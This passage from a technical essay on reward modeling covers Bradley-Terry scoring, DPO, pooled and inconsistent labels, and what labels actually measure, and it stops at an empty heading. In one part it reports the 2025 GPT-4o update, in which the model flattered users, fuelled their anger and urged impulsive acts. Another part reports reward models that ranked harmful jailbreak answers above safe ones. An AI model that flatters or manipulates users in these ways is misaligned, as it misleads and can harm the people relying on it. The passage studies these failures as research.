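The comparisons identify only the ratio, and the standard formula sets b to 1. If hurried annotators judged the same two answers, A and B, and picked A only 60% of the time, the fitted gap would shrink from 1.386 to 0.405. The size of the unit also matters when developers train a policy on the scores.

### Links between prompts

If each answer had its own free score, we could put all the answers on one scale only if the comparisons linked them into a connected network. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model: rating language models in chatbot arenas, where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and reward modeling. They cite arena data in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, N answers appear in only N/2 comparisons, each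 answer once. These comparisons form isolated pairs, so we could not use free scores to compare answers from different pairs.

A reward model can still score new answers because the same parameters process every text. If annotators prefer coding answers that include a test, the network can learn to give such answers higher scores, including on prompts that were not in the data. Springall used a simple version of this approach in 1973, making each score a weighted sum of known features. Sun and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how smoothly true values vary with the features, the differences between a suitable neural network's scores approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows.

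Sharing parameters carries what distinguishes one answer from another across prompts, but it doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Suppose a simple reward model adds w for each citation in the answer and v for each word in the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share the prompt's length, so v cancels when we subtract their scores. The gradient for v is therefore always zero, and v keeps its starting value. The same is true of the constant term in the final layer of the standard design. In a deep network, the features of prompt and answer mix, so the levels do move during training. Their final values depend on the architecture, the starting parameters and the optimizer, because other levels would fit the labels equally well.

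Annotators could supply the missing links by comparing answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues give another reason to do this: annotators should get more of these comparisons right if people find it easier to tell answers apart when their true values differ more, and if values vary more between prompts than within one. In their worked example, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and this rises to 84.3% if the spread of true values more than triples. The argument assumes that an answer to a tax question and a poem have values on the same scale, and that annotators can perceive those values. People can say which of two tax answers they would rather have received, but it's less clear what question they are answering when they choose between a tax answer and a poem.

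### When the best score is infinite

If annotators had preferred A to B in all 100 comparisons, a larger gap would always have made the data more probable, and no finite gap would be best. The same problem arises for a classifier when every answer with a citation is marked "helpful". L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite maximum exists, and is unique once the overall level of the scores is fixed, if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other. The condition fails if an answer never loses, or if a group of answers has never been compared with the rest.

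Butler and Whelan show that when the condition fails, the maximum likelihood probability that A beats B is 1 if a chain of wins leads from A to B but none leads back. If there is no chain in either direction, any probability from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

Both results apply to ordinary reward-modeling data. When each pair has one label and each answer appears in only one pair, every answer won or lost its only comparison. With free scores, the fitted probability of every observed preference is then 1, and the fitted probabilities for all other pairs are arbitrary. A neural network doesn't have free scores, but if it is large enough to order every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss. Rankings don't help, because all the pairs from one ranking agree with a single order. According to Lambert, the annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and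 nine answers per prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, but the top answer never loses.

So developers need something besides the likelihood to obtain finite scores, such as a penalty on large scores. Suppose A won a single comparison, and we add λ times the sum of the two squared scores to the loss. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.63 higher than the other score, and the model predicts that A would win 84% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 3.36 and the prediction is 97%. The label is the same in both cases, so the predictions differ only because of the penalty, which acts as a Bayesian prior.

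Developers can also stop training early. Starting from equal scores with a step size of 1, gradient descent on that comparison gives A a probability of 73% after one step, 82% after two and 95% after ten. Lambert reports that developers most often go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. InstructGPT's developers kept all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses, because the model overfitted when they scattered these closely related pairs through the training data. A 95% prediction from a reward model trained like this therefore partly reflects the step size and when training ended. It may still be accurate, but showing that requires testing the model on new comparisons.

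### A policy that contains its own reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual training objective, which is to make the policy's average reward high while penalizing its divergence from a reference policy. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function r, the policy that best meets this objective is

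π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the reference policy and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we take logarithms and solve for the reward, we get

r(x, y) = β log[π(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when we subtract the scores of two answers, like any other prompt-specific constant. What remains is

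loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry loss with a different formula for the score. An answer's implicit score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such scores can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. In practice, however, a network that must generate text as well as rank it may generalize differently from a separate reward model.

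Because the score is now a ratio of probabilities, fitting a preference means changing the policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy assigns A and B equal probability. To match the 80% preference for A, the policy must make A about a million times as probable as B, because the logarithm of their probability ratio must be 1.386/0.1 = 13.86, which is the logarithm of 4¹⁰. If the data contain one label per pair, or annotators are unanimous, the best-fitting score gap is infinite, and the likelihood keeps improving as the rejected answer's probability falls toward zero, whatever β is. Azar and colleagues raised this overfitting problem in 2023. DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits the same comparisons by maximizing the same likelihood, so the questions about labels and constructs still apply.

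### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary. Best-of-N sampling picks the same answer if we square all the scores (assuming they are positive) or apply any other strictly increasing function to them. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal, which means the reward model ranks any two answers in the same order as their true values.

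We can't observe true values, so Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the truly better answer at least half the time, and more often when the true difference is larger. If annotators do better than chance on every pair, the true order agrees with the most labels in the long run, so an engineer can aim for it by maximizing agreement. This requires neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor calibrated probabilities.

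The formal guarantee for imperfect models is much weaker than this informal argument. It ensures that a model orders even half of all pairs correctly only if the model agrees with more than 98% of the annotators' labels. Neither reward model in the *DualEval* comparison reached 90%. The assumption about annotators may also fail. In world B, users trusted citations that didn't support the answers, so they would choose the worse answer whenever it was the only one with a citation. Maximizing agreement with their choices would then put those pairs in the wrong order.

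Sun and colleagues suggest an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. It is trained on individual answers rather than pairs, with each chosen answer labeled 1 and each rejected answer labeled 0, and its predicted log-odds of being chosen are used as the score. This method works best when an answer's opponents are random. In the original A, B and C data, B won 80 of its 200 comparisons and C won 40 of its 100, so the classifier would give both the same score. Bradley-Terry scores B 0.405 higher than C, because half of B's comparisons were against A, the strongest of the three. If annotators had compared A with C as often as the other pairs, the order of the win rates would have matched the order of the Bradley-Terry scores.

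How much more than ordering a developer needs depends on what the scores are for.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right |
| --- | --- |
| Showing the best of several answers to one prompt | The order within each prompt |
| Forecasting how often people will prefer one answer to another | The size of each gap, as log-odds |
| Training a policy to raise its average score | The relative sizes of the gaps |
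| Adding a helpfulness score to a safety score | The gaps on each scale, and an exchange rate between the scales |
| Withholding every answer below a fixed score | The level of each prompt's scores |

Comparing policies by their average score requires more than the order of the answers, because applying an increasing function to the scores preserves that order but can change which average is higher. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 1.5, while a policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1. If the middle answer scored 2, the order would be the same, but the second policy would have the higher average.

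### Reward models in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind. He finds that none of the many proposed changes to the loss has become standard. One option models a whole ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two answers, this reduces to Bradley-Terry.

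Developers who can check answers automatically often use yes/no labels. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution, for example to a mathematics problem, is correct, and a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is sound. Developers usually train both with the cross-entropy loss from the previous section. A model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley-Terry model, even though its labels record correctness rather than preference.

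The generative judge departs most from the conventional reward model. It is a language model that reads instructions, a prompt and two answers, then writes a verdict such as "A", "B" or "tie". Developers can use an existing language model for this without fitting it to comparisons, so its verdicts needn't be consistent with any set of scores. Lambert says many developers now use such judges to create preference data, which they can then use to fit a Bradley-Terry model or run DPO. He also reports that generative judges, even those trained specially for the task, tend to score lower than conventional reward models on tests of reward models.

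Developers also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Lambert classes them as a form of AI feedback tailored to each prompt. If a judge awards points for each criterion an answer meets, the rubric's author sets the score's zero and unit. Seven points out of ten then has a stated meaning for that prompt, unlike a Bradley-Terry score of 2.0. But the author also has to decide how many points to give for an accurate figure and how many for a clear explanation, unless someone collects labels and fits those weights by maximum likelihood.

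## What do the scores mean when the comparison model is wrong?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one score and that the logistic formula converts the two scores in any pair into that pair's preference rate. In the A, B and C example, a 70% preference for A over C violated this assumption, but the software still returned scores. Real labelers can also violate it by disagreeing with one another or judging some pairs more carefully than others.

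### The closest available model

When the model family doesn't contain the distribution that produced the data, maximum likelihood estimates still converge as the data grow, under fairly mild conditions. They converge to the member of the family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from that distribution. Halbert White gave a general account of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. The Stanford lecture handout *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derives the limit from the fact that the expected log loss equals the divergence plus a constant.

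For comparisons, let q_ij be the true probability that a labeler prefers i to j, and let ρ_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. The fitted scores approach the ones that minimize

sum over pairs of ρ_ij × D(q_ij‖σ(r_i − r_j))

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, one set of scores makes every divergence zero, so the shares ρ don't affect the limit. Han, Luo and Xu (*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, 2026) prove that maximum likelihood is then consistent for a wide range of comparison designs. If the model is wrong, a better fit to one pair means a worse fit to another, and the shares determine how much weight each pair's error gets in the loss.

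Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the gap between the fitted scores of B and C is 0.15. If annotators compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the gap falls to 0.02. The gap changes only because the engineers changed how often each pair is compared, since people's preferences are the same in both cases.

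Misspecification also invalidates the usual standard errors. The Stanford handout derives a "sandwich" formula that remains valid, but it only measures how far an estimate may be from the limit. Even if an engineer knew the limit precisely, the scores could still be wrong about all three preferences.

### Labelers who want different things

Reward models usually pool the labels of many people without recording who gave which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", such as the labeler's identity or the instructions the labeler received. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up and each item has its own free score, the Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data ranks the items by Borda count. An item's Borda count is its average win rate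 against the other items.

Suppose 51% of labelers rank A over B over C, 49% rank B over C over A, and none of them make mistakes. A wins 51% of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is 0.51. B wins 49% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 0.745, and C averages 0.245. The fit therefore puts B first, with a score 0.71 above A's, although a majority prefers A to both B and C.

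| Pair | Labelers who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

As noted in the previous section, the likelihood equations require each item's predicted wins to equal its actual wins. When all pairs are equally common, an item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the observed win rates.

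A developer could reasonably want either A or B to score highest. Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, and some voting rules always elect such a candidate. But 49% of these labelers rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Either way, the developer can't conclude from B's higher score that most people prefer B to A.

The outcome also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared B with C less than about one forty-eighth as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first. A would also win if the 51% of annotators falsely reported that they prefer C to B, because the win rates would then be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of Borda count. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory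 to RLHF*, consider it less pressing for reward models, where there are very many possible answers.

Dai and Fleisig also list differences between labeling and voting that limit how literally we should take the theorem. Voters typically rank all the candidates, but each labeler sees only a few answers, and few labelers see any given answer. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. A network that shares parameters across sparse comparisons may not reproduce the Borda order exactly.

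Siththaranjan and colleagues found effects of pooling in a real dataset. In half of its comparisons, labelers had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the pooled model on 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The pooled model's scores were a compromise between the two instructions, because its input didn't include which one the labelers had followed.

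### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison also leaves out how strongly the labeler prefers one option. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of benefit, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks their favorite. The fitted gap is log(60/40) = 0.405 in A's favor, but on average B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. If the 60% preferred A by 10 units and the 40% preferred B by 1, the labels would be identical and A would be better by 5.6 units.

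Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method for turning comparisons into scores can always recover even the order of average utilities, however many comparisons it has. They give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

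They also show that, under mild further assumptions, the scores rank answers by average utility if people's differences from each answer's average utility are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each one. The grant breaks this condition because its value varies between users far more than the value of most other advice does.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the discrepancy can be. Options run from 0 to 1, and each option's average utility equals its position. Everyone agrees on the value of an option below 0.8, while an option above 0.8 is worth either twice its position or nothing, with equal chances. The option at 1.0 has the highest average utility, but it wins only about 55% of its comparisons, compared with 89% for an option just below 0.8. The fitted scores closely follow the win rates.

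Average utility is also problematic because it requires a common unit for different people's benefits and can be dominated by a small group with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Pooling labels from different people can also produce majority preferences that no single ranking satisfies, even when each labeler is consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

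If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If 80% of comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between each of the other pairs, A scores 0.28, C scores 0 and B scores −0.28. The model then predicts that 57% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C. If B and C were the most common pair instead, B would score highest. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that chess-style ratings generally depend on who plays whom when players can form a cycle in which each is more likely than not to beat the next.

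Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether a single set of scores can fit the preference rates. The test converts each rate to log-odds and adds these around a loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. Scores that fit exist if and only if the total is zero for every loop. If A is preferred to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 70%, the majorities agree on one order, but no set of scores fits the rates because the total is 1.386 + 0.405 − 0.847 = 0.944.

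Scores can't satisfy the test in general because there are too few of them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so describing people's preferences could in principle take 45 separate probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model has only nine free parameters for ten items, as Fang and colleagues note.

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the Bradley-Terry model were true. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the corresponding probability rose to 6%.

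The misfit in these votes was small, about 0.001 bits per comparison after a rough correction for noise. But the votes compare whole language models, averaged over many prompts and users, so we can't tell from them how often preferences between answers to a single prompt are circular. By contrast, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study of about 200 chess programs whose results the Bradley-Terry model described poorly.

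### Noise that varies

Labelers who agree on what they want can still produce misleading scores if some pairs are harder to judge. Xing models each comparison as

log-odds of choosing the first answer = default + attention × true difference

The default covers influences unrelated to the difference in value, such as which answer came first. Attention is a multiplier of zero or more that describes how well the labeler detects the difference. If there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, attention only changes the unit of the scores.

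Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C are easy to tell apart, so 88% of labelers choose B. A's advantages are harder to see, so only 60% choose A over B, and only 60% choose A over C. The majority is right on every pair, but A's average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.64, so the fit ranks B above A when all pairs are equally common.

Here a developer could recover the order by counting majorities, because the example assumes that the better answer always gets more votes. If the defaults are unknown, counting majorities fails too, because the same preference rates are compatible with any true values. Xing draws particular attention to even splits. A 50-50 result can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that labelers didn't notice. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the 50% estimate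 more precise.

Variation between labelers does less harm to the ranking if labelers are assigned to pairs at random. Suppose careful labelers choose the better answer 95% of the time and hurried ones 60% of the time. If each pair gets the same mix of labelers, the pooled preference rate still rises steadily with the true difference. If the careful labelers judge answers to coding questions and the hurried ones judge poems, the coding scores will be more spread out, even if the answers to both kinds of prompt differ equally in quality. If different labelers judge different pairs within one prompt, the ranking can reverse, as it did for A and B.

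Labelers can vary a great deal in how sensitive they are to differences between the options. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, in 31,854 trials. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds of a choice was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. This was a visual task with a known correct answer, so we can't infer from it how much people vary when they judge chatbot answers.

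### When the wrong model ranks correctly

The Bradley-Terry model can be wrong and still rank answers correctly, which is often all developers need. This can happen when each answer has one score and the preference probability rises strictly with the difference between scores, even if the true curve isn't logistic. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that, under these conditions, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The Bradley-Terry fit also ranks answers by average win rate when all pairs are equally common, so in that case it recovers the true order.

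The fitted scores can still rank answers correctly without such a curve if people's preferences have a property called strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as the larger of the other two majorities. An answer that beats another head to head then does at least as well against every third answer, so its average win rate can't be lower. The property fails in the voting example because 51% prefer A to B and 100% prefer B to C, but only 51% prefer A to C.

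Fitting the wrong curve can put answers in the wrong order if annotators don't compare all pairs equally often. Suppose Thurstone's bell-curve model is true, the error in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, and four answers W, X, Y and Z are worth 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0. Annotators compare only W with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z. In the long run, W beats Y 84.1% of the time, Y beats Z at the same rate, and X beats Z 97.1% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits all three rates perfectly, but it puts W 3.34 above Z and X 3.52 above Z, so it wrongly ranks X above W. This happens because the two 84.1% rates imply a different win rate for W over Z under each model, and annotators never compared W with X or Z.

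Win rates wouldn't be a safe substitute for Bradley-Terry scores, since an answer may win often only because its opponents were weak. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) observes that when some pairs are never compared, rankings by win rate can differ from Bradley-Terry rankings even if that model is true.

These guarantees also concern the order of labelers' pooled preferences. In the 60/40 example, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly and ranks A first, as most people do, but the fit doesn't show which answer brings more benefit.

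### What richer models need

In a mixture model, there are several types of labeler, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. With two types and n items, the unknowns are n − 1 score gaps for each type plus the share of labelers in the first type, or 2n − 1 in all. Four items give seven unknowns but only six pairwise probabilities, while five items give nine unknowns and ten probabilities. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with at least five items, these probabilities determine both sets of scores, except in special cases that together have measure zero. The proof assumes exactly two types, each following the Bradley-Terry model, and exact knowledge of the probabilities, so it doesn't establish how many labels an engineer would need. Many earlier methods required several comparisons known to come from the same person or type.

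Without such assumptions, pairwise comparisons can fail to distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of labelers rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits 50-50. The same would happen if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. Asking each person to rank all three answers would separate the two cases, because a divided population would produce only two of the six possible orders. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for richer feedback of this sort when labelers differ in unrecorded ways. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the related possibility that some disagreement appears only because the labeling form makes people choose when they would rather not. Adding a "no preference" button would provide evidence about whether this happens.

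Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, and the probability that A is preferred to B is the probability that a random draw from A's bell curve exceeds one from B's. This model needs no new data, but it assumes the bell-curve shape and treats the two draws as independent, although the same labeler judges both answers. It can't recover the intensity of a preference either, because a 60% preference for A over B fixes only the difference in means divided by the combined spread, at about 0.25.

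On the dataset with two kinds of instruction, the distributional model detected the mixture. It attributed 89% of the score variation to the answers themselves for the helpfulness half, 77% for the harmlessness half and 53% for both together. The researchers then scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, to penalize answers that labelers might judge very differently. In another version of the model, with fixed score levels, this cut how often it preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary pooled model. The penalty suits cases where disagreement signals danger, but in the college chatbot it could push down information about the Pell Grant even further.

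Annotator-specific models give each labeler their own scores or noise level. Fitting them requires a record of who gave each label, and either enough comparisons per person or an assumption that people with similar features have similar preferences. To compare one labeler's scores with another's, the developer also has to separate strong preferences from careful judgment, because both produce larger gaps between scores. Ratings of preference strength may help, though *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses such ratings, does not assume that its fitted scale measures annotators' noise. Response times may also help. In the experiment with rotated bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, while their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference.

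General preference models predict the probability of a preference for each pair directly, without scores, so they can represent circular preferences. They need direct comparisons of many more pairs, or an assumption about how the probabilities for different pairs are related. Developers must also choose a rule for turning these probabilities into a policy. One option is the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It may choose among answers at random. In the circular example, it gives A, B and C a third of the time each. In the example with 51% and 49%, it always gives A, although B has the higher Bradley-Terry score.

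## What do the labels record?

Even if a reward model predicts every annotator's choice correctly, whether its scores indicate helpfulness depends on why the annotators chose as they did. Their labels may accurately record something other than what they were meant to measure. Annotators may also have no stable opinion to report, read a word like "harmful" in different ways, or respond to the wording and layout of the screen.

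### Medical costs and medical need

Many US health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rank patients with commercial software. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get.

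The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified for the program patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

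The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

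The label explains this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions were also the same. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Treatment that a patient never receives doesn't add to the bill, so the patient looks healthier in the cost data, and even a model that predicted costs perfectly would underestimate the patient's need.

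To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospitalizations. Each row of the table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on one algorithm, among patients not used in training.

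| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared these algorithms by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first, which is worst at finding sick ones.

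The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how ill they were. Illness also doesn't directly measure how much a patient would gain from the program, although health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most. Cost was a defensible label for part of the program's purpose, since health systems wanted to reduce spending, but it was a mistake to read predicted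 cost as medical need.

### Thumbs-up for agreement

Chatbot users can also give accurate labels for the wrong quantity. Someone who presses thumbs-up after an assistant praises their bad business plan truthfully reports that they liked the answer.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it found that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and it believes this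 probably amplified the change in behavior.

This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the thumbs data were only one of several changes. The company thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse. The post doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much those data contributed.

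OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Such trials rely on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, a higher thumbs-up rate can't show that the model has become too agreeable. The testers' impressions were evidence from outside the label, as the medical records were for the health algorithm.

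### No stable opinion

Costs and thumbs-up marks record something definite, but survey answers may not, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the answers to some questions were close to random.

Ghafouri and colleagues look for the same problem in ratings used to train and study chatbots. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but must answer to complete the task. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects the person's own values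 or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

The researchers analyzed PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. They used a small language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

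Some of these differences may be reasonable. Almost all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a person can sensibly give two different answers different ratings. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that in four of these pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference is expected. The three pairs they considered equivalent are better evidence of inconsistency. On these, 29% of people gave ratings more than 15 points apart, and 17% more than 30 points apart.

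For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM where the prompt, answer and chatbot were the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including all those involving greetings and other routine exchanges, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person rated a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive. Four cases were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

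Forty-four cases are too few to estimate these proportions precisely. The proportions also cover only the inconsistent pairs, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The person who rated the greeting at 10 and 100 may have had no opinion or may have misread the scale.

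Random inconsistency would partly cancel out when developers average many ratings. In PluriHarms, however, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may arise because people who rate nearly everything above 90 have little room to give ratings 15 points apart, so they tend to count as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the gap as how much mean ratings shift when inconsistent annotators are filtered out. But if the two halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

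Filtering also changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the verdicts depend substantially on whose ratings count. The dataset has no separate measure of harm, so we can't conclude that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models. Inconsistent annotators would also be hard to screen out in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation between annotators.

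### Different readings of one word

Annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still interpret the same question differently. Suppose two annotators are asked which of two replies is more helpful to a user who has just lost a job. One reply gives accurate information about unemployment benefits in a blunt tone, and the other is kind but vague. The first annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and always picks the blunt reply, while the second takes it to mean emotionally supportive and always picks the kind one. Both would pass any test that repeats the question, because each would give the same answer every time.

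Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish annotators who are answering different questions from annotators who really differ in values, because developers should handle the two cases differently. If both annotators meant the same thing by "helpful" but disagreed about which reply was better, a developer might want a model that represents both views, such as one of the mixture models described earlier. If they were answering different questions, the developer should ask those questions separately, so that one reply can get a high score for information and a low one for support.

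Finding such differences takes other methods. Developers can interview annotators about what they think the word means, or use differential item functioning analysis, a technique from psychological testing. The technique compares people from different groups who have similar overall scores and looks for individual questions they answer differently. If two groups of annotators agreed on accuracy, clarity and tone but regularly disagreed on "helpful", they would probably be interpreting that word differently.

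### Influence from the interface

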